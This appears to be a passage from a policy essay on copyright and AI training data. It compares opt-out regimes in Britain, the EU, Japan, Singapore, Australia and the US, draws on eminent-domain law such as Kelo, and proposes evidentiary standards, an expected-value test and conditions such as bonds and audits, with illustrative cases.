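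In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether an assessment with no preferred option satisfied section 135, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It probably did, because the Act required an assessment of each option's impact but no recommendation. Still, the assessment gave no amounts for economic impact, which most readers of the Act would have expected.

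Little has changed since. In August 2026 the government told supporters of Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, that it was still reviewing best practice on disclosure. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee on culture and media, asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and noted that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended.

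For now, developers need creators' consent to train in Britain, but the biggest can avoid this by training a model elsewhere, such as in California, and selling it in Britain. The High Court ruled in 2025 that an image generator trained abroad was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures, because there was no evidence that the model contained them. Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to reverse that ruling, but according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal will leave some issues open.

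### Can an opt-out replace consent?

An opt-out treats silence as permission. A landowner facing eminent domain can't refuse a road, but an author who opts out can keep a developer away from her work. She has less protection in other respects, because a government that wants land has to find the owner, give notice and pay. Under an opt-out, the author has to find out about the copying and object in the right way, and she gets nothing if she doesn't.

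Objecting in the right way is hard. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to avoid. Some programs ignore it, and blocking one that also feeds a search engine can make the site harder to find. The file applies only to that site, so it does nothing for an illustrator whose pictures other people have posted elsewhere. She can attach a notice to each image file, but social media sites often remove it. If a song has three writers and only one objects, the legal effect is unclear.

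The timing of objections is a problem for both owners and developers. Once a developer has trained a model, a new objection does little to remove what the model has already learned. OpenAI told the British government that if owners could object at any time, the company would have to recheck its data before every training run.

The burden of opting out falls mainly on people with little time or technical help. About 93% of businesses in Britain's creative industries have fewer than ten staff. Large publishers cope much better, and by one estimate 79% of the top news sites already use some protection against AI companies' software. An opt-out would therefore leave large publishers with roughly the control they have now and let developers use the work of many others who would have refused if asked.

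A better design would let owners register a single objection covering every copy of a work, and require developers to check the register and publish their sources. An owner's silence would then be much better evidence that they didn't mind. Developers object that a work can have several owners and that many works carry no reliable label. These are fair reasons to expect an imperfect register, but it could still be useful for books and recorded music, where publishers and record companies already keep catalogues.

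### The European Union

The EU adopted its opt-out in a 2019 directive, which member states must write into their own laws. One copyright exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes, and owners can't opt out of it. A second lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right, in machine-readable form if the work is online. Both apply only to works that the user can lawfully access.

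The EU's claimed benefits were research and innovation. The European Commission's 2016 proposal covered only research organisations, and lawmakers added the general exception during negotiations. No economic assessment from those years could have covered competition from today's chatbots, which didn't exist yet. The 2019 directive requires the Commission to review its effects, but no sooner than June 2026.

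European judges are still working out what the general exception covers. Courts in Hamburg held that the exception protected LAION, the group behind the picture collection, when it copied a photographer's image to build a dataset. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics and later reproduced them. The EU's highest court has not yet answered a national court's questions.

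Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must name large public datasets and describe the programs that collected material from the web, but it doesn't have to list individual works. An author can therefore learn what kinds of sources a developer used, but usually not whether it used her book.

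In a letter to Australia's prime minister, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights-holder groups wrote that the European opt-out doesn't work in practice. They have an interest in saying so, and the British officials thought it was too early to judge. But nobody has produced good evidence that the opt-out works.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's law dates from 2018 and Singapore's from 2021. Campaigners often describe both as simply allowing AI training, but their conditions differ a good deal:

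| | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Can the owner refuse? | Partly: official guidance excludes works behind technical restrictions, which can include robots.txt | No |
| Pirated copies | Not settled by the main conditions | Allowed if the user didn't know |
| Main limit | The copying must not be for anyone's enjoyment of the "thoughts or sentiments" in the work, or unreasonably harm the owner | The user must have lawful access |
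| Payment to owners | None | None |

Japan's condition about enjoyment separates a program that analyzes a novel from one that gives readers something like it. According to guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception doesn't cover producing material similar to protected works or copying datasets sold for analysis. A developer whose program generates manga in a living artist's style would have trouble relying on the exception. American developers sometimes cite Japan as a model, but they are asking for broader permission.

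Nobody seems to have measured what either law achieved. The nearest evidence comes from comparing groups of countries. American researchers found that technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use rules spent 5.25% more on research and development than those in countries with stricter laws. Other studies link broader exceptions to more AI patents and more new AI organisations. The British officials cited this work but warned that the link between flexible rules and investment may not be causal. The United States, for example, has both fair use and Silicon Valley, and such comparisons can't easily separate their effects.

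Japan had a broad copyright exception years before ChatGPT appeared, yet companies still train many of the leading general-purpose models in the United States and China. This suggests that permission to copy is a small part of what a country needs to attract developers, though it doesn't show that the law failed, because Japanese firms might have done worse without it. The British officials similarly wrote that even a broad exception might not bring the training of leading models to Britain unless other barriers, such as energy prices, came down too.

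### Australia

In a 2025 interim report, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a copyright exception for text and data mining, according to the law firm Thomson Geer (2025). The government rejected the exception that October. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said that AI offered significant opportunities but that Australian creatives had to benefit too, according to Arts Review's *Federal Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*.

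The government then asked its advisory group on copyright and AI about legal ways to use copyrighted material, the status of work made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, according to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*. None of these topics concerns how much growth an exception would bring.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia AI copyright fight* that by July 2026 several AI companies, including Anthropic, were offering to spend billions on Australian data centres in return for a copyright exemption, and that the governing Labor party was divided. Two days later, the trade magazine AdNews quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) as saying that nobody should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control". A government could claim that an opt-out gives artists that control.

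By September, journalists had seen plans that seemed to go the other way. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that ministers were considering allowing training on Australian content. According to the rights holders' letter, one version would protect developers from lawsuits if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) compared the plans' opt-out with the British plan. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) told American writers that their work would be covered too.

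These were options under discussion, and *No free pass for AI*, a note from the law firm Hamilton Locke, expects a draft law only in early 2027. Exempting developers once they have signed a set number of licensing deals looks particularly weak. A company could license from ten big publishers and then use everyone else's work for free, so the money would go to owners who were already able to bargain.

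The Australian offer resembles the one General Motors made to Detroit, a large investment in exchange for other people's property. The promised benefit doesn't come from the copying, since a data centre in Sydney would bring the same construction jobs if it trained models on licensed books or only answered customers' questions. But Australia can still do what Detroit didn't and write the promised investment into the law, so that the exemption ends if the money doesn't arrive.

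### The United States

The White House has taken the developers' side without asking them for evidence. President Trump called payment "not doable" in July 2025, on the day the White House published its AI plan, and added that China wasn't paying. The plan didn't address copyright. The March 2026 framework called training lawful but left the question to the courts.

None of this has the legal effect of a statute, and neither does the Justice Department's brief for OpenAI. The administration has not asked Congress to authorise the copying openly, or published an estimate of what the country would lose if developers had to pay. The brief's security argument is a reason to do both. If the government thinks training on American books is vital to defence, Congress could permit it for that reason, limit the permission to models used for defence, and fund payments to the authors.

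Members of Congress have mostly proposed strengthening copyright owners' rights rather than exempting AI training. The TRAIN Act, which a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena developers to find out whether they had trained on their work. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that used their copyrighted works without express consent. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

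### How this compares with *Kelo*

The British opt-out would easily have passed the test in *Kelo*, because a minister could rationally believe that it would attract investment, and the US Supreme Court required little more than that. Britain stopped partly because its officials couldn't produce a forecast they trusted, whereas New London went ahead on a jobs forecast that no court had tested.

Justice Stevens's objection to judges testing forecasts doesn't apply to Britain's requirement, because Parliament demanded the evidence and nobody had to prove anything to a judge. The requirement was also mild, since the Act set no minimum benefit and would have let ministers go ahead after publishing a discouraging assessment. Publishing one still made it awkward to claim that the economy depended on the change.

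The British approach had drawbacks. More than a year after the Act passed, creators still don't have the disclosure rules that over 90% of respondents supported, and small developers still can't train on the open web without legal risk. Asking for evidence before changing the law also favours whoever benefits from the current law. In Britain that is the copyright owner, at least formally, but in the United States, where developers keep copying while the courts decide, waiting mostly helps the developers.

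## How strong should the evidence of a future benefit have to be?

Britain's Parliament required an assessment of how a copyright exception would affect the economy, but it didn't say how convincing the evidence had to be. American judges in land cases have accepted very weak evidence. Possible standards range from a plausible story, which nearly any promise about AI meets, to proof, which almost none meets, with several in between. An AI developer's chances therefore depend heavily on which one a judge or legislature picks.

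### Five possible standards

| Standard | What it requires | What an AI developer would have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable purpose | A legitimate aim that the use could rationally serve | A plausible account of how its models help the public |
| Reasoned plan | A record of the options and the reasons for choosing one | A document naming the model, the kinds of work, the expected benefit and the alternatives it rejected |
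| Independent review | Outside experts check the forecast | Its data, assumptions and test results, for reviewers it didn't choose |
| More likely than not, and dependent on the use | A better than even chance that the benefit will arrive and that people would lose it without the use | Evidence that the product will work, and comparisons with models trained on licensed or open works |
| Near certainty | Almost no doubt | In practice, a finished product whose benefits people can already measure |

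**Conceivable purpose**, the standard the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Midkiff*, would require almost nothing of an AI developer. Justice Kennedy suggested a minimum in *Kelo*, though, writing that judges might presume an improper purpose if the claimed benefits were "so trivial or implausible" that nobody could take them seriously. Better medicines and faster research are clearly above that minimum.

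A reasoned plan helped New London win its 2005 eminent domain case in the U.S. Supreme Court, though a plan shows only that officials thought about a project, and they can be wrong. A similar plan would still improve on what AI companies have published, because they seldom connect a particular benefit to a particular kind of work. To write one, a company would at least have to explain why it needs novels, for example.

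Independent review can be lenient about evidence. In July 2012, British officials sent their assessment of a copyright exception for text mining to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's forecasts. The committee gave it a green rating fifteen days later. According to the committee's *Exception for copying works for use by text and data analytics* (2012), the officials had no reliable monetary estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity, and their 2% improvement was only an illustration. The committee approved the assessment while still asking them to explain what products the exception would support. The exception that became law covered only non-commercial research, so a mistake would probably have cost owners little. The same leniency towards commercial AI training would be much more serious. The committee also reviewed the first assessment of Britain's 2024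 options on copyright and AI, and the UK Government says that any future bill would need a fuller one.

Reviewers also have to agree on what to count. *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025), by the technology trade body CCIA, suggests measuring the effects of copyright rules through investment, GDP or consumer welfare. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising policies, advises officials against comparing options by their effect on GDP, because most proposals affect the whole economy too little for anyone to estimate the difference credibly. CCIA's advice that costs and benefits should both come from the same policy change is better. That rule would stop developers from crediting a training exception with all the gains from AI, and creators from blaming it for every job lost to AI.

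**More likely than not** is the usual standard of proof in civil lawsuits, and Michigan applies it when the government takes private land. Before 2006, the owner had to show that a taking was improper. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Acquisition of Property by State Agencies and Public Corporations*, the government now has to prove by a "preponderance of the evidence" that the taking is for a public use. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, explains this as slightly more than 50 percent of the evidence. If the government's reason is that the property is blighted, it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between that and the one for a criminal conviction. Michigan's rule concerns the purpose of a taking, so using it to test forecasts of public benefit would extend it.

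An AI developer would have to prove that the benefit will arrive and that it depends on using the works without consent. If the evidence makes each claim 60% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 36%. A judge who asked separately whether each claim was more likely than not would approve the use, although the copying probably wouldn't produce the benefit.

**Near certainty** is close to the "reasonable certainty" that the owners in *Kelo* asked for. AI developers would find it nearly impossible to meet before training, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. It would also favour companies that had already copied the works, because they would have a finished product to show, unlike a newcomer that had asked for permission first.

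### Two proposals from land law

New York's environmental review law requires state and local agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before going ahead. Levine-Schnur and Wagner, who found no measurable gain in jobs from New York City's development takings, want a similar procedure for economic promises. They accept that judges can't assess a forecast themselves. Judges would instead check that the government had followed four steps:

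1. Independent economists review the forecast.
2. The government, not the owner, has to show with data that the benefits are realistic and substantial.
3. The plan contains specific, measurable commitments, such as a number of jobs.
4. People affected by the project get a real chance to contest the forecast before they lose their property.

The procedure needs a point at which somebody can stop the project. Officials must approve a taking of land before construction begins, but AI developers copy works before they have to defend doing so. A legislature could require approval before copying too. A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline must get a certificate of public convenience and necessity from a federal commission before it can use eminent domain. Hren, in *The Case for Heightened Scrutiny*, a student journal article, proposes a similar certificate before anyone takes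 land for AI data centres in places short of water. Hren argues that a data centre can usually go somewhere else, so the need for any one site is weak. A novel is even easier to replace than a site, which supports requiring a certificate for training data as well. The developer would file its forecast, authors' groups would reply, and an agency would decide before the copying began.

The obvious objection is that a review would delay projects. Critics of environmental review complain about lawsuits and higher costs, and in June 2025 California exempted advanced manufacturing and most new housing on urban infill sites from its environmental review law. Levine-Schnur and Wagner reply that the review should be proportionate to the project. A university laboratory might file a short form, while a company that wants millions of books would pay for a full study.

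Biologists can count the fish in a river before anyone builds a dam, but economists have no comparable method for predicting what a general-purpose AI model will do. The review would therefore work best on narrow claims. Levine-Schnur and Wagner similarly think their safeguards matter less when a taking provides actual medical services, as in the Utica parking dispute, than when officials promise general growth. An AI company could apply that reasoning to a diagnostic tool that hospitals already use, but not to a promise that AI will improve medicine.

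Hoffman, who collected the twelve failed projects, would give judges more power. The private developer would have to pass four tests before the government could take anyone's land:

| Test | What a land developer would show | An equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The public purpose isn't reasonably achievable without the taking | Licensed, open or older works wouldn't do |
| Vagueness | A use for every parcel, with a timetable, funding and signed contracts | A use for each kind of work, a named product, a date, and a hospital or school that has agreed to use it |
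| Market conditions | Demand that exists now, supported by market studies or letters from tenants | People or organisations that want the product now |
| Accountability | Binding job guarantees, with penalties | Binding promises about results, access or price, with penalties |

The necessity test is much stricter than the weak form that American courts usually apply, and many AI developers would fail it for published books. The vagueness test is probably the most useful, because it would be easy to apply and would rule out promises that nobody could check.

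The market test works less well for new technology. Hoffman's example of bad planning is Bunker Hill in Los Angeles, where the plan included 20,000 parking spaces for suburban visitors, although few suburbanites wanted to go there because of the district's reputation for crime. A judge could have seen the problem from the evidence available. But a judge in 2021 would also have found little demand for chatbots, which more than a billion people now use. For AI, it would be fairer to count existing demand in the developer's favour than to require it.

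The necessity, vagueness and market conditions tests are meant to filter out bad projects, while the accountability test makes the developer pay if a good project fails, even because of events nobody foresaw. Hoffman expects well-planned projects to go ahead anyway. Some might not, since a company that would owe money after a recession has a reason to promise less, but more modest promises would also be easier to believe.

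Hoffman would also give former owners a right of first refusal. If the government abandoned the project, they could buy their land back at the price it had paid them, so it couldn't profit by selling the empty site. Many states already have laws of this kind. An author still has her book, so she would instead regain control over its use in training. If a company got permission to copy medical textbooks for a diagnostic tool and then dropped the tool, its permission would end and it would have to delete its copies. It couldn't use them for another product or sell the collection unless the owners agreed.

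### The expected-value test

A legislature could also compare the likely gain with the loss directly. The use would pass if:

**benefit × probability × attributable share > loss**

Suppose a developer promises a benefit worth 100 in some common unit. The benefit has a 50% chance of arriving, and 5% of it depends on using the works without consent. The expected gain from that use is 100 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5. If creators lose 4, the expected gain doesn't justify the use, even though the promised benefit is 25 times the loss.

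British officials also calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to move to change the answer. In this example, the use would break even if the probability were 80%, the attributable share were 8%, or the benefit were 160. Reviewers who can't agree on the exact numbers may still agree on whether 80% is believable.

The UK government's manual requires other corrections, which mostly count against developers:

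- **Optimism.** Officials must reduce their estimates of benefits because forecasters tend to hope for too much. At its peak, the General Motors plant in Poletown employed 59% of the projected number. Cutting the benefit of 100 in the same proportion would reduce the expected gain from 2.5 to about 1.5. One factory is no basis for a general rule, but it shows how large the correction could be.
- **Delay.** Benefits count for less the later they arrive. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 in five years' time is worth £842 today. Effects on health and life get a lower rate of 1.5%, which makes the same £1,000 worth about £928, so a medical project loses less by being slow.
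- **Sunk costs.** Money already spent doesn't count. A company can't argue that it should keep its permission because it has already spent billions on training.

The loss should likewise exclude work that creators would lose to AI even if developers had licensed everything. If only half of the loss of 4 depended on the unlicensed copying, the loss counted would be 2, and the use would pass.

This test can give a different result from the more-likely-than-not standard. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth 1,000, and 5% of that benefit depends on the use. The expected gain from the use is 5, which exceeds a loss of 4, although the project will probably fail. Investors often accept bets like this, and a society that refused them would miss some important inventions. But the formula rewards exaggeration, because a developer whose case fails can make it pass by claiming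 a bigger benefit. A legislature that used the formula would need someone independent to supply the numbers.

The formula also leaves out rights. It supports overriding an author who would refuse at any price, even if the gain is only slightly larger than the loss. Governments can also override landowners who refuse to sell, but under eminent domain they pay for the land they take.

The formula also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. An unpaid licence fee costs the author exactly what it saves the developer, so the two cancel out in a total for society as a whole. That total could be the same whether a company shared its gains with ten thousand illustrators or kept everything. For this reason, British officials have to set out separately who gains and who loses. They also treat national security as something they generally can't price, so the Justice Department's main argument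 for OpenAI would have to be left out of the formula.

Estimation error is probably the biggest problem in practice. If each of the three figures in the example could be half or double the estimate, the expected gain could be anywhere from 0.3 to 20, a range that easily includes the loss of 4. The formula is useful for exposing weak arguments, such as crediting one set of works with the whole benefit of AI, but it often can't settle a close case.

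### How heavy should the burden be?

Developers can reasonably argue for a light burden of proof, because people have always been bad at forecasting new technology and can underestimate it as well as overestimate it. For example, if the law had required a reliable forecast of the recent wave of mathematical results, nobody could have supplied one.

Delay can also cause deaths. If a regulator held back a tool like the Swedish mammography software for a year, some women would be diagnosed later, and nobody could compensate them properly. Medical urgency is a good reason to exempt tools that don't use the disputed works and to decide quickly about those that do.

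Creators can answer that the company forecasting the benefit also gains from the forecast and holds most of the evidence. A novelist can't test whether training a model requires her books, since only the developer has the data and computers to do so. She also loses control of her book as soon as the developer copies it, while the public may wait years for the benefit.

Training is also hard to undo. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can delete the books afterwards and block the model from quoting them, but the model keeps what it learned and the company keeps its head start over competitors. If deleting the files is the only penalty, companies have a reason to copy first and delete if caught. Regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage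 company, delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures.

Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest that developers save copies of a model throughout training. If a source later turned out to be unauthorised, the developer could return to the last copy saved before the model was trained on it and resume training without it. This is a good idea for works added late in training. But developers usually mix their sources together from the start, so the last clean copy might have had almost no training. They could avoid the problem by leaving disputed works until the end, though the model might then learn less from them.

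Irreversibility is a weaker objection to AI training than to demolishing a neighbourhood. Companies replace their models every year or so, and a legislature that changed its mind could keep the disputed works out of the next one. The old model might still have some influence, since developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, but most of the harm would stop growing. Still, a freelance illustrator could lose customers within a few years, and the legislature couldn't bring them back.

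### Conditions that replace prediction

A legislature that can't tell whether a forecast is right can turn it into an obligation.

Permission to train might have a **time limit** of, say, three years, after which the developer would have to show what the public had received. Models it had already trained would need their own rule, or the company could keep selling them after the permission ended. After *Kelo*, according to Hren, Florida instead used a waiting period, requiring governments to wait ten years before transferring taken land to a private owner. Few companies would lobby for a taking that they couldn't profit from for a decade.

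Audits let outsiders check what a developer copied and what resulted. To protect developers' trade secrets, Utsunomiya and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer show mathematically that it had left out certain works without revealing the rest of its data. Inspectors would still have to check that the proof covered all the data the developer had used.

Payment into escrow, an account held by a neutral party, can protect authors while a court or tribunal decides what they are owed. A legislature could also ask for a performance bond, money that the developer loses if the promised benefit doesn't arrive. Suppose the bond is 10 units. A developer who thinks its project has a 90% chance of success expects to lose 1, while one who privately thinks the chance is 20% expects to lose 8. The bond therefore most discourages developers who exaggerate, and no judge has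 to predict whether the benefit will arrive. It should be separate from authors' fees, because authors lose the same amount whether the project succeeds or fails. A small laboratory might not be able to lock up much cash, so the bond would have to depend on the project's size.

**Public access duties** guarantee part of the benefit, much as Michigan's continuing accountability test does when a private owner receives land taken by eminent domain. In the Utica dispute, a covenant reserves the land as parking for hospital visitors and staff, and opens it to everyone outside business hours. An AI company might have to offer its model free to public hospitals and libraries, or at a regulated price. That would reduce its revenue, so a legislature that asked for too much could end up without the product.

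Penalties only work if someone can check whether the developer kept its promise. A developer can be held to "a tool in fifty public hospitals by 2029" but not to "faster science". The penalty also has to be larger than what the company gains by exaggerating. Having the company put the money in escrow at the start is better than suing it afterward, as North Carolina did with VinFast, because the money is still there if the company goes bankrupt and can't pay a fine.

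### A medical model, a chatbot and a song generator

The standards lead to quite different results in three invented cases. All the figures are illustrative and use the same units.

| | Medical model | Chatbot trained on novels | Song generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised benefit | 100 | 500 | 20 |
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attributable share | 25% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected gain | 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
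| Loss to creators | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Share needed to break even | 5% | 1.3% | 28% |

A non-profit group wants to train a model to help doctors in small hospitals recognise rare diseases. It would use journal articles, textbooks and old case reports, many of whose owners nobody can trace. The project has a conceivable purpose and could produce a good plan. It would fail the more-likely-than-not standard because the group admits that the tool will probably not work. But its expected gain is five times the loss, so a strict rule about probability would stop the most worthwhile of the three projects.

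Hoffman's necessity test would improve the project without stopping it. The group can reach the big publishers, so it should license their articles and use without consent only the work whose owners it can't trace. In return for permission, it could accept a three-year limit, publish its results, pay a modest fee into a fund and give the tool free to public hospitals. The permission would end if the group later sold the model to a company that wanted a general chatbot.

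The group might also want thousands of recent novels to make the model talk more kindly to patients. The novels might contribute half a percent of the benefit, an expected gain of only 0.2, so the medical purpose doesn't justify copying them. Reviewers should therefore apply the test to each kind of work separately.

The chatbot's benefit has mostly arrived, so the company could meet even the near-certainty standard if it had to prove only that people find the product useful. It can't easily prove that it needs modern novels whose authors haven't agreed. The use fails at a share of 1% and passes at 1.4%, and no existing experiment on a full-sized model is precise enough to tell the two apart. A reviewer could require the company to train smaller models with and without the novels. The results would be useful evidence but might not hold at full size.

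A rule that depended on that fraction of a percent would be close to arbitrary. The company should ask the publishers and authors it can find, because it has the money and staff. For those it can't find, a legislature could allow the use with an opt-out, payment and an audit of the company's sources. Under Hoffman's vagueness test, the company would also have to say which abilities it expected the novels to improve, so that an auditor could check afterwards whether they had improved.

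**The song generator.** A start-up sells a program that makes songs on request, trained on commercial recordings. Cheap music for small films and cafés is a conceivable public purpose, so the project would pass the standard in *Kelo*. It fails the expected-value test even if success is certain, because even then the gain is only 2. Record companies own much of the music and are willing to license it, so most of the benefit would remain if consent were required. The loss is also relatively large, since the songs compete with the recordings used to train the program.

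The start-up's best argument is that record companies may refuse to talk to it before it has a product. The attributable share might then be 50%, which would make the expected gain 9, well above the loss. A legislature could address this by letting the start-up copy recordings for a one-year private trial, with no sales or public release. After that, the start-up would have to license the recordings or delete both the copies and the model.
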